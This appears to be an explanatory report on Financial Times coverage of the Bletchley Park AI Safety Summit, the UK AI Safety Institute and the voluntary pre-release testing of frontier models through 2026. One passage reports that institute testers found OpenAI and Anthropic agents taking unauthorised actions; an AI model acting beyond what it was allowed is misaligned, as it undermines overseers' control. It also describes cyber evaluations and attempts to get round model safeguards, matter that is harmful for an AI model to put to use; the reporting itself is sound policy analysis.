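# The Financial Times on the Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit and the UK AI Safety Institute

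## How the summit and the institute came about, and what the FT reported beforehand

On 1 and 2 November 2023, the British government hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the Buckinghamshire estate where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War. It was the first international summit on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence, and 28 countries and the EU endorsed a non-binding statement on AI risk, the Bletchley Declaration. Six days before the summit opened, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced a new government body to test AI models, the AI Safety Institute (AISI). Both projects continued after his government left office. More summits followed in Seoul, Paris and elsewhere, and the institute still operates, though it was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

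The Financial Times (FT), a London business newspaper that keeps most of its journalism behind a subscription, had both political and technology reporters covering the story. In April 2023, the FT's magazine published a long essay on AI risk by Ian Hogarth, an investor who by the summer was chairing the government taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute (AISI). George Parker, the paper's political editor, reported the summit's announcement in June.

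### Why Britain held a summit on "frontier" AI

Sunak, a Conservative, became prime minister in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Investment in AI and public use of it then rose sharply, and Insurance Journal's *Britain to Host First Global Summit on Artificial Intelligence Safety* (2023) described regulators around the world as scrambling to draw up rules. Sunak saw a chance to make Britain "not just the intellectual home, but the geographical home" of AI regulation, a line Reuters recalled in *Britain appoints tech expert, diplomat to spearhead its AI summit* (2023), carried by The Express Tribune. Britain appointed Matt Clifford, from the technology world, and Jonathan Black, a former senior diplomat, to lead work on the summit. From early September, according to the UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023), they held talks with other countries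 and leading AI developers, while the science secretary, Michelle Donelan, met civil society groups.

The summit focused on frontier AI, which means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In its press release on the venue and dates, the UK government stressed risks "at the frontier of development". In 2023, frontier AI included systems such as OpenAI's GPT-4, which would not qualify now. A program that screens job applications is not frontier AI, however much harm it does.

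According to ITPro Today, Joe White, Britain's technology envoy to the United States, said Sunak concentrated on existential risk, the kind that threatens humanity's survival, to avoid duplicating work in the G7 and other forums. The Institute for Government (2023), a London think-tank, noted criticism of a "narrow cast list" and of a "doom-laden focus on hypothetical future risks". Chatham House's *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023) described a different complaint, that Britain was adding another process to a crowded field, and responded that this summit would have a distinct focus.

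### From taskforce to institute

The government created the Frontier AI Taskforce in June 2023, and AISI followed in October. The Institution of Engineering and Technology's *UK and US launch AI safety institutes* reports that ministers presented the institute as an evolution of the taskforce. Hogarth stayed on as chair, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio was to lead the institute's first report.

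According to *The case for a little AI regulation*, in the newsletter Platformer, the British Embassy in Washington said AISI would test new kinds of frontier AI before and after release, for risks ranging from bias and misinformation to the extreme case of humanity losing control of AI. Today the AI Security Institute's programme is similarly broad, though its emphasis differs. Its website lists research on how far models can help with cyber attacks, how well developers' safeguards withstand misuse, whether models behave as intended, whether they can copy themselves or do AI research unaided, and how they might sway people's views. The institute publishes much of this work and releases free testing software, including a tool called Inspect.

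AISI cannot block a model's release or make a developer hand a model over. Pre-release testing depends on voluntary commitments from the companies, which no law enforces. This was still the case three years after the summit. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published on 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham "asked" AI companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation. A month earlier, Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, had described the institute as treading "a delicate path" while calls for regulation grew louder.

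The AI Security Institute has large resources for a body with so little formal authority. It reports funding of £66 million per financial year and more than 100 technical staff, and it has priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing capacity. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (24 October 2026) added £120 million. The Treasury did not say what period that sum covers, so it can't simply be added to the annual figure.

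The institute's website is out of date and still places AISI in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Burnham broke up that department in July 2026, and responsibility for the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, the central department that supports the prime minister, under the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). The same reorganisation created an "AI Taskforce", which Ollie Ilott leads, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). It handles AI strategy across government and is separate from the 2023 taskforce, which Ilott also directed before becoming director of AISI. That autumn, Jade Leung, formerly AISI's chief technology officer, became the institute's vice-chair and the new taskforce's security adviser, as the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*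 (2026) announced. Hogarth is still the chair.

### Hogarth's essay on "God-like AI"

Hogarth's route into government began, at least publicly, with an essay in the FT. Longreads' *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI* recommended the essay on 14 April 2023, about two months before the taskforce existed. Today in the Markets' repost, *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, has the full text without a paywall.

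Hogarth wrote as an insider who had backed more than 50 AI start-ups since 2014 and co-wrote the annual "State of AI" report. The essay opens at a dinner in London in February 2023, where he asked a researcher how far away artificial general intelligence was. By that he meant, roughly, a computer system that can produce new scientific knowledge and do any task a human can. "It's possible from now onwards," the researcher replied. Hogarth conceded that other estimates ran from a decade to half a century or more. He was angry that a handful of private companies were making decisions that could affect everyone alive, with no democratic oversight.

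Hogarth calls the far end of this development "God-like AI", a superintelligent computer that learns and develops on its own, understands its surroundings without supervision and can transform the world. He is alarmed because research on alignment, the effort to give AI systems goals that match human values, had not grown nearly as fast as computing power and funding. The computing power used to train the largest models had grown a hundred-million-fold in ten years. Funding had risen from $23 million for DeepMind in 2012 to a cumulative $20 billion for at least eight organisations by 2023. For the 2021 edition of their report, Hogarth and his co-author counted fewer than 100 people working on alignment across the main laboratories, about 2 per cent of DeepMind's staff and 7 per cent of OpenAI's.

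Hogarth recalled that before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists knew enough to show that the bomb would almost certainly not set fire to the atmosphere. No one could calculate the danger of large language models in advance, because developers "grow" them instead of programming them line by line, and their abilities can jump when a developer adds ten times more data or computing power. Hogarth did not expect the companies to stop on their own. Their leaders believed that success would benefit humanity and that the technology would be safest in their own hands, and venture capitalists rewarded them for going faster.

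Hogarth included the opposing view of the institute founded by the AI researcher Timnit Gebru, which had dismissed dangerous God-like AI as "hype" that helps companies attract capital, and wanted regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour. He replied that present and future harms overlap and that an industry with billions to spend can work on both. This is a fair answer about priorities, but it doesn't address whether bigger models lead to God-like AI at all. On that question he relied on the trend in computing power and the companies' stated aims. The essay anticipated what governments would come to fear. It closes with an AI that improves itself once someone has cut humans out of the loop, and in November 2026 Burnham warned of much the same thing after conversations with AISI and the heads of the laboratories.

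He proposed drastic remedies, including a thought experiment he called "the Island". Experts would build God-like AI only inside a sealed, highly secure facility, the law would forbid all other attempts, and nothing would be released for commercial use until it was provably safe. He cited Cern, the intergovernmental particle physics laboratory near Geneva, as a real precedent and said he would support turning the leading companies into something like it. In the short term, he urged governments to control access to the newest chips during 2023 and to question AI executives under oath, with a complete record of the security problems found in testing. Soon afterwards, a column that Today in the Markets also reposted, apparently another FT piece, discussed the hearings and the Cern proposal.

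The body Hogarth went on to chair looks modest beside this programme. He wanted executives to answer under oath, whereas AISI relies on developers agreeing to show it their models. He also disclosed in the essay that he was a small shareholder in Anthropic, one of the companies whose models the institute would test. FT readers therefore had an unusually full account of what the future chair believed and owned before he was appointed. After his appointment, the paper was reporting on an institute whose head had made his case in its pages.

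### "Like-minded countries": the FT's reports from June to October

Today in the Markets' *Britain to host first global AI regulation summit in autumn* reproduces Parker's article of 7 June 2023. The article centres on Sunak's visit to Washington, the day before he was due to meet President Joe Biden, and covers AI alongside critical minerals, arms for Ukraine and the personalised Barbour jacket that Sunak had brought as a present. Parker reported that Sunak would tell Biden that Britain could lead in setting "guardrails" for the technology. Sunak "bristled", Parker wrote, when someone asked whether a midsize country could lead a debate that Washington and Brussels had already joined, and answered that Britain was "a global leader in AI".

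The government announced the summit that Wednesday, and other outlets reported it as well as the FT. The FT's headline used the word "regulation" where the government's announcement had "safety". Sunak had talked of making Britain the home of AI regulation, so the FT's choice was reasonable, but it fitted the government's position less and less well as the year went on. In September VOA, the American broadcaster, relayed an FT report that British officials wanted a less "draconian" approach to regulating AI than the EU's. By the time of the summit, Platformer was citing a Washington Post description of Sunak's policy as light-touch and friendly to business.

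Downing Street told reporters that the summit would bring together "like-minded countries", and Parker added that China was likely to be excluded. The government invited China within about three months.

The FT returned to the question of China's participation in late September, when Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, and James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, spoke to the paper during the UN General Assembly in New York. According to the report, the government had first promised a meeting of like-minded countries only. "I don't think we can have meaningful multilateralism without engaging with China," Dowden said, though he added that the government was still "working through" the exact nature of China's participation. Cleverly argued that China would be active in AI whatever Britain did. The timing was awkward because a parliamentary researcher's arrest on suspicion of spying for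 Beijing had just become public, and sections of the Conservative party were attacking Sunak's policy of engagement with China.

The same interview contains the FT's closest thing to advance notice of AISI. Dowden was confident that the taskforce, which had £100 million of government money, could become "a permanent institutional structure, with an international offer". This was an accurate outline of what the government did next, and Sunak announced the institute about a month later. But Dowden gave no name, budget or date, and the FT placed the remark well down a story about China, so probably few readers took it as news of a new institution.

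On 19 October, Bloomberg reported that Sunak wanted the text that countries would sign to describe AI as able to cause "catastrophic harm" (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023, *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable*).

The argument over China went on until the week of the summit. Chatham House's *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (2023) recounts that Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor as prime minister, wrote to ask him to reconsider the invitation. Another senior Conservative, Iain Duncan Smith, told reporters that the decision was "astonishing". Sunak defended it in his 26 October speech announcing AISI. In remarks quoted in *UK insists on inviting China to AI get-together*, he said that no serious strategy for AI was possible without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers. He could not promise that the Chinese would come. The Independent reported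 that if they did, they would join only the first day's discussions, and the second day would be for like-minded countries. Parker's June forecast was wrong about the summit as a whole, but the phrase Downing Street had given him still described the second day.

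## The Bletchley Park summit in the FT's news and opinion pages

The summit produced one joint text, the Bletchley Declaration, on its first day, Wednesday 1 November 2023. It required little of the governments that agreed to it, but they included both the US and China. Much of that week's coverage, in the FT and elsewhere, was about which of those facts mattered more.

### What governments agreed to

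The UK government's full text, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), begins with the benefits of AI and its existing uses in housing, employment, education, health and justice. The governments acknowledge risks in these uses too, including bias, threats to privacy and deceptive content. They discuss frontier AI only from the fourth paragraph, defining it as general-purpose models that match or exceed "the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", plus some narrower systems that could also cause harm. They attribute the risks to deliberate misuse and to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and worry most about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

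In the strongest sentence of the Bletchley Declaration, the signatories acknowledge a "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm", but the text does not use the word "existential". Milligan and Deutsch had reported in October that Sunak wanted the word "catastrophic" included.

The governments "resolve" to cooperate on frontier risks, support an international network of scientific research and keep a global dialogue going. Their agenda is to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and for each country to write its own policies, recognising that approaches "may differ based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". Under that caveat, the EU could go on drafting a law and Britain could decline to write one without either breaking its commitments.

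The text puts no obligation on companies. It says developers of frontier AI have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including testing, and the governments "encourage" them to be open about how they plan to measure and limit dangerous capabilities.

It is hard to see how anyone could prove that a country had broken this agreement. It sets no penalty, creates no body to check compliance, and gives no threshold, such as an amount of computing power or a test score, above which a model counts as frontier AI. Read literally, "today's most advanced models" means those of November 2023, and a great many models meet that standard in 2026. The agreement also sets no deadline, though the governments "look forward to meeting again in 2024".

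The list of 28 countries and the EU includes the whole G7, China, India, Brazil and Indonesia. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda are the only African countries on it, and Russia is absent. New Zealand joined in October 2024.

The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) called the Declaration "a landmark agreement". In *The Bletchley Declaration is no game changer, but it's a solid start*, a Fortune newsletter, Meyer (2023) saw it mostly as "a pretty good snapshot" of how the participants understood AI that autumn. Meyer's description is closer to the Declaration's wording, so the case for "landmark" has to rest on who agreed to it.

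### China's delegate and China's scientists

At the time, the US had introduced new controls on chip exports, and China had responded with controls on graphite. Donelan, the science secretary, told the FT that China's presence at the summit was "monumental", according to the Chartered Institute of Export & International Trade, a British trade body. About five weeks earlier, Dowden had argued in an interview with the paper that multilateralism without China would not be meaningful.

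Other reports partly support her. Reuters (2023) identified the Chinese delegate as Wu Zhaohui, the vice-minister of science and technology, who said Beijing was ready to collaborate more on an international "governance framework". Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023) called it a diplomatic coup that American, British, European and Chinese representatives had stood together on stage. But Wu was only a vice-minister, and Dowden said it "might not be appropriate for China to join" some of the sessions. The text was also non-binding, so Beijing gave up very little by agreeing to it.

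That week the FT reported that several Chinese academics due at Bletchley Park, including the computer scientist Andrew Yao, had signed a statement about existential risk. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Chinese scientists acknowledge xrisk & call for international regulatory body*, reproduces three paragraphs of the article. In them the FT reported that the group wanted an international regulatory body, compulsory registration and auditing of advanced systems, and "shutdown" procedures, and wanted developers to spend 30 per cent of their research budgets on safety.

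The statement is in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), dated 31 October. The FT's summary matches it only loosely. The signatories asked for an "international coordination process" and a network of research and governance institutions, which is some way short of an international regulator. They also wanted at least a third of AI research and development spending to go on safety. The FT may have had an earlier draft or spoken to the signatories, but its summary makes them seem keener on an international regulator than their text does.

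In Fortune on 1 November, Meyer presented the story as a call for stricter measures than those in the Declaration or in President Biden's executive order on AI, issued that Monday. The comparison with the Declaration may be Meyer's own, because the reproduced paragraphs date from before the summit opened and describe the proposals as more focused on existential risk than Biden's order and the EU's planned AI Act. Comparing the two texts confirms that the proposals were stricter than the Declaration.

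| | Scientists' statement | Bletchley Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Worst outcome | "Existential risk to humanity" | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| Registration | Compulsory above a capability threshold, open-source copies included | None |
| Outside scrutiny | Compulsory independent audits | Encouragement to be transparent |
| Dangerous systems | Red lines that trigger immediate shutdown | No equivalent |
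| Spending on safety | At least a third of developers' AI research and development | No figure |

Meyer also wondered whether the statement showed where official Chinese policy was heading, but it was weak evidence of that. Only four of the 19 signatories gave a post at an institution in China. Yao had convened the meeting behind the statement at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, with Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University, Yoshua Bengio and the Berkeley professor Stuart Russell. The scientists came from several countries and were pressing all governments to go further, and the Chinese members were not speaking for the Chinese government.

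The group has continued to meet since the news story. Jiang's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* lists five of these dialogues, from Oxford in 2023 to London in 2026.

### Did the Americans "upstage" Sunak?

Sunak had announced AISI on 26 October as the world's first AI safety institute. Biden signed his order on 30 October. On the summit's opening day, the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, told delegates that the US would set up an institute too, while Vice-President Kamala Harris spoke elsewhere about American AI policy.

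On 3 November the FT published "America is a friend, it's not trying to 'upstage' the UK". Gill cites the piece as part of the debate over the American institute in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, a comment for the Institute for Government, but the footnote gives no author. The headline sounds more like a reader's letter or an opinion piece than a news report, and the quotation marks around "upstage" suggest a reply to someone who had already used the word.

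Bloomberg's reporting is relevant to whether that reply was right. A British official told Bloomberg that Washington had disclosed its plan for an institute months earlier, and that the announcement was meant to coincide with the summit. An American official also described close cooperation. If the British official was right, Sunak's government already knew about the American institute when he presented his own as the world's first, six days before Washington's announcement.

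Officials on both sides had an obvious interest in playing down a quarrel, and Bloomberg did not name them. Bloomberg also reported that Harris spoke away from the conference to get more press attention, and that her team was pleased with how much she got. Raimondo called for cooperation but added that "we will compete as nations". Anand Menon, director of the think-tank UK in a Changing Europe, said the US "definitely cut across the summit" and called the timing "insensitive".

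The FT's headline is probably right about the institute but somewhat too favourable about the speech. It also addresses the easier question of what the Americans intended. They could overshadow their host without meaning to, because their industry was so much larger. Bloomberg cited figures that put investment in British AI companies at $4.4 billion in 2022, less than a tenth of the American total. Parker had already touched on the problem in his June article.

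Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, responded to the complaint in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*. He argued that a more optimistic country would have taken quiet pride in a smaller power's initiative that worked as a "forcing function" on the superpower. He had Biden's order in mind more than the American institute, but he offers no evidence that Washington wrote the order sooner, or differently, because of Bletchley. His argument works better for the institute, since the summit does seem to have determined when the Americans announced it. Meyer doubted that anyone had lost, given the White House's assurance that the two institutes would work together.

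Sunak and the White House also disagreed about which AI risks to emphasise, though talk of upstaging tended to hide this. Just before the summit, ITPro Today contrasted Sunak's warnings that humanity could lose control of AI with the White House's attention to bias, displaced workers and national security. Harris set out the American view in a speech of her own, and FT commentary was closer to her position than to Sunak's.

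### "Technocrats not terminators"

The evidence for that comes from *Data Policy Digest*, a newsletter from Connected by Data, a British group that campaigns for the public to have more say over data and AI. Its roundup of reactions includes an FT piece titled "In AI, focus on technocrats not terminators" and says the FT "welcomed the move towards the mundane". The newsletter credits the piece to the FT without naming a writer. It might be an editorial giving the paper's collective view, but it could equally be a staff column or a guest article, because the newsletter credits news stories in the same way.

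*UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington think-tank CSIS, judged that the summit and Sunak's conversation with Elon Musk on the closing evening pushed long-term risks to the forefront of the discussion, which casts doubt on a move towards the mundane. Martin heard "a very polite but fundamental disagreement" at Bletchley. Some delegates feared human extinction, while others, such as Meta's team, thought the dangers fairly mild. Martin put himself in between, with people he called "securo-pragmatists", who see AI as a set of mostly useful technologies with separate and manageable problems.

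These accounts are compatible, because delegates talked a good deal about catastrophe but agreed to the technocratic work of research, testing and more meetings.

Martin's own argument for focusing on mundane risks drew on the history of cyber security. A decade or two earlier, he wrote, governments had prepared in good faith for a "Cyber Pearl Harbor" that never came, and had paid less attention to the ordinary software flaws that let criminals and hostile states steal data on an industrial scale. He feared they would make the same mistake with AI. The precedent shows that governments can prepare for the wrong disaster, but not that they were doing so this time, because the case for AI's extreme risks rests on what more capable systems might do, and the cyber security of the 2000s has little bearing on that.

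The FT's headline has held up only in part. The technocrats did get their institutes and reports, but the fear dismissed in the headline with a film reference has moved closer to the centre of government, as Burnham's warning in November 2026 showed. Hogarth, who had raised that fear with FT readers in the spring, was one of the technocrats by the time of the summit.

The FT had also covered arguments about who should be included. Connected by Data's list of articles from before the summit includes an FT piece called "AI policymaking must include business leaders", again with no author. The FT was the first to cover an open letter with more than 100 signatories that asked for communities, civil society and workers to have a voice. Connected by Data was not a neutral party, because it had coordinated the letter with the Open Rights Group and the Trades Union Congress.

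If "business leaders" meant the heads of AI companies, the plea was unnecessary, since Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all came. Companies that only use AI could more reasonably say they had been overlooked. The letter's complaint was better founded, although some civil society delegates attended. In the Declaration, governments gave civil society a role in AI safety while, as Meyer pointed out, civil society groups were complaining that the summit had shut them out.

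### Whether the gamble paid off

Gill made the most careful case that the summit had succeeded. Key delegates had confirmed very late, and American assertiveness beforehand could have made Britain look lightweight. But Sunak came away with the Declaration, an agreement on testing models, a scientific report led by Bengio with advice from an international panel, and further summits in South Korea and France. Gill wrote that two weeks earlier this would have looked like "the upper end of plausible outcomes".

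That is a comparison with expectations, which were low. Gill was also less positive than the title suggests, writing that other countries had "humoured" Britain's claim to leadership as much as embraced it, and that British influence over AI might already have peaked.

In *Inside the U.K.'s AI Safety Summit*, for TIME, Perrigo (2023) also found limited but meaningful progress, with few details behind the promise that laboratories would give governments early access to their systems. In *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance*, Kinnard (2023) quotes Sunak as saying that the summit's achievements would "tip the balance in favor of humanity", but nothing in the Declaration justifies that claim.

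Sunak then helped overshadow the summit himself by interviewing Musk. Gill found the interview oddly deferential, Martin called it "silly", and Connected by Data thought it eclipsed everything the summit had achieved.

Some of the disappointment came from the event's name. Martin observed that to many Europeans, a "summit" means exhausted leaders haggling over a binding text until four in the morning. A good answer to people who expected a treaty is that Bletchley was closer to a conference, and that Britain had not taken it from a better-prepared host, so the alternative was no meeting at all.

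It is a weaker answer to Menon, who told Bloomberg that a summit's success depends mostly on the follow-up. He wanted Britain to start regulating soon, and feared "a triumph of style over substance" if it got the next stage wrong. Jonathan Berry, the AI minister, had already said that the government planned no AI bill for the coming session of Parliament. Sunak defended this by saying that a government has to understand what the models can do before it can regulate them, and that the new institute would provide that understanding. The institute has survived and grown, but companies' cooperation with it is still voluntary.

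## The promise to let the institute test models, from 2023 to 2026

The agreement on testing was made on 2 November 2023, the summit's second day, which Sunak had reserved for like-minded countries. Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the US and the EU joined it, but China did not. The companies involved were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google and its subsidiary Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. Britain published the agreement as a chair's statement, which is a host's summary of a meeting's conclusions, and it was not legally binding.

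People who knew the agreement well described it differently. According to the FT, the companies had agreed to let AISI evaluate their powerful models before release. Hogarth wrote in February 2024 that they had agreed "governments should test their models before they are released". A company that left AISI out would be breaking its word under the FT's version, but under Hogarth's a test by the American government might be enough. This difference mattered a great deal in 2026, though hardly anyone had reason to care about it in 2023.

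### "CEO-dependent": the FT's reports of early 2024

A few weeks before the government published its plans for AI regulation in February 2024, the Financial Times reported that ministers were preparing "key tests" for deciding when Britain should legislate. They would consider a law if AISI's systems failed to identify risks, or if companies broke their voluntary commitments. One person familiar with the plans said they would also consider one if companies resisted an update to those commitments, such as a request for access to code. Even then, ministers would want evidence that a law would reduce the risks without stifling innovation.

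The test about AISI missing a risk was odd, because ministers would probably learn of the failure only after the risk had caused some harm, and they would be late in starting to draft a law. The test about broken commitments was more practical, provided everyone agreed on what the commitments were.

An unnamed government official, franker about the arrangement than ministers were, told the FT, "We're currently lucky because we're reliant on goodwill on both sides." The official said this could always break down and was "very character-dependent and CEO-dependent". Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, objected that the government was learning to detect risks while "leaving itself powerless to do anything about those risks". With so much money at stake, he expected companies to abandon voluntary commitments once "their market incentives move in a different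 direction". The FT understood that evaluations had begun, but it was unclear how AISI would conduct them or how much access the companies would give.

On 7 February the FT reported the companies' complaints, which Gale (2024) summarised for China Daily in *AI firms 'want clarity from UK over tests'*. Developers wanted to know how long the tests would take and what would happen if AISI found a fault, and they wanted the institute to move faster. People close to the companies pointed out that the companies had no legal obligation to change or delay a product because of a test.

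Hogarth replied on LinkedIn with his sentence about governments testing models, and said the institute was "putting that into practice". But the companies had already accepted testing in principle and were asking about the terms. A government spokesperson came closer to answering them, saying that AISI would share its findings with developers "as appropriate" and that the government "would expect" them to act before launch on any risks it found. The FT said the episode showed the "limitations of relying on voluntary agreements", which was a fair conclusion from the evidence in its story.

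That week, the government was already talking about "future binding requirements". Labour went further in its 2024 election manifesto, promising binding regulation for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. In November 2024, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary in the new Labour government, told an FT conference that a bill the next year would make the testing agreements legally binding. Parliament had not passed such a law by November 2026.

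### What the institute found when it had access

Goodwill did produce results. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of tests that began in November 2023. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-release evaluations, but it cites the annual report of the department that then ran the institute, not an independent source.

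The best-known test concerned Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 but held back from general release because it was so good at finding unknown software flaws. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes how the AI Security Institute tested the model on two kinds of task. In capture-the-flag challenges, it had to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The harder tasks were multi-step simulated attacks on whole networks. The institute found continued improvement on the challenges and a significant jump on the simulated attacks. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish a 32-step attack on a simulated network, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

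AISI tested a newer version a month later. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that this version completed the same simulation, "The Last Ones", in six of ten attempts. Ten attempts is a small sample, so the rise from three successes to six could easily be luck. The newer version also completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts, which is better evidence of improvement because no model had completed that simulation before.

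The April result quickly reached people outside AI. City AM's *AI security officials test Anthropic cyber threat* reported that Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, had relayed the researchers' verdict that Mythos was the "most capable model we've ever evaluated for cyber". Meanwhile, officials from the Bank of England and the Treasury prepared to meet finance chiefs about the danger. Without AISI, ministers would have had to rely on Anthropic's own description of Mythos, and a company has commercial reasons to make its model sound formidable.

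AISI also published findings that were awkward for the companies that supplied it with models. In August 2026 its testers found OpenAI and Anthropic agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) taking unauthorised actions in the laboratory.

### The model that AISI did not get

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026. About a week later, Lucy Fisher and Madhumita Murgia reported in the FT that Anthropic had not given AISI the model to test before release, although comparable American organisations had received it. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* describes their story in detail and adds that the site had not independently verified it.

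British officials told the FT they feared a wider protectionist shift among American AI companies, which they saw as aligning themselves with the Trump administration. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that people familiar with the matter described concern in both Whitehall and the institute. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) summarizes the worry as a fear that only Washington would end up reviewing frontier AI.

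In public the government was much calmer. The Cabinet Office said the institute "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". It added that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release the previous week. The nearest thing to a complaint was a general remark that AI's risks "do not stop at national borders".

Anthropic gave no public reason for not submitting Mythos 5.1 to AISI. Its launch announcement described the model as "only available to a set of US organisations" (quoted in Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). The company said it was working with the US government to extend access to partners at home and abroad as quickly as possible. Mythos 5.1 had looser safeguards than ordinary models, and Anthropic offered it only to vetted users in cyber security and the life sciences.

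This makes the case less clear than "skipped UK tests" suggests. If no foreign organisation could have the model yet, AISI was excluded along with everyone else outside the US. The EU's cyber security agency, ENISA, also had no access to 5.1, though it had begun testing the older Mythos 5 on 10 September after months of talks.

There had been earlier signs that Washington was involved. In June, the US temporarily restricted exports of Mythos 5 and its sister model Fable 5, cutting off foreign users, after the Commerce Department raised concerns that people could get round the models' safeguards. By July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) had reported that the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The FT established that AISI was being left out too, although it had been promised access.

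### Was it a first?

According to The Next Web, Fisher and Murgia reported that this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from AISI before launch. That is hard to accept for the whole period since Bletchley Park. Politico reported in 2024 that several of the companies had not yet given AISI pre-release access, months after promising it. If Politico was right, major models had already come out without AISI seeing them first.

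Other outlets made a narrower claim. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, wrote that AISI had missed the pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model for the first time, and Jones likewise wrote that the company had never bypassed the institute before. This claim is easier to believe, though it also depends on what Anthropic did in 2024. The safest claim is that Anthropic had been giving AISI its models but withheld this one. A breakdown in working cooperation is arguably more serious than a slow start, so the story was important even without the FT's broader claim.

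### Washington's request and its withdrawal

On 24 September, Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge of Politico reported that the White House had asked both OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them, which explained much of what Anthropic had left unexplained. Stan (2026) recounts in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day. A senior American official told Politico that the aim was to secure US systems before sharing models with partners. The official said the companies had to wait "because they're American companies" and that this was the policy for every new frontier model.

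The officials who had spoken to the FT were therefore right that Anthropic seemed to be acting in line with the administration. Politico also reported that Anthropic appeared to have complied so far. But if the government had asked the companies to hold back, "protectionist" is a poor description of them. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg, so neither has said how far the request determined its actions.

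A rule that the US tests first is also milder than a rule that only the US tests. The milder rule is compatible with AISI's examination of GPT-6 Astra in early September, if American testers had already finished with it. It could still do damage, because AISI would get only the time left before launch. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted Politico's report as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. In Stan's account, though, the only model Politico identified as withheld was Mythos 5.1.

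The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its decision. American developers could again give Britain early access to their models without getting into trouble with the White House, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which carried Reuters' summary of The Telegraph's report. Neither the White House nor the companies immediately responded to Reuters. The reversal restored the position of November 2023, when companies could choose whether to share their models with AISI.

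### Would a law have made a difference?

Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, thought the September case proved that an institute which waits for companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth", and he wanted governments to make independent testing mandatory. Birtwistle had made the same argument in 2024, before there was an example to cite. But Birtwistle had expected the promise to fail because of the market, and the official who spoke to the FT had worried about the characters of chief executives. Neither had mentioned to the FT that another government might interrupt the arrangement, as one did, at least in part.

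That weakens the case for solving the problem with a British law. The usual way to compel a foreign company is to make testing a condition of selling in the country, and such a law would not have covered Mythos 5.1 because Anthropic was not selling it in Britain. Parliament would have more leverage over models on general sale, but if British law required a company to share a model and the American government asked it not to, the company might launch late in Britain, or not at all. A law would still settle the companies' obligations to AISI, which the 2023 agreement left open to at least two readings.

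Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change drew nearly the opposite conclusion to Newton-Rex's. He called the FT's report "just the start of what is to come" and dismissed as "unserious" any British AI strategy that relied on AISI beyond the next two years. He reasoned that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. The reversal in October, after a few weeks, weakens his case somewhat, but it is weak evidence of what will happen over the next two years.

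Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, was more concerned with who was able to do the tests than with Britain's standing. He called the decision a "worrying precedent" and argued that AISI has more overall capacity than its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). If he is right, letting only American testers examine a model makes the testing worse for everyone, including Americans.

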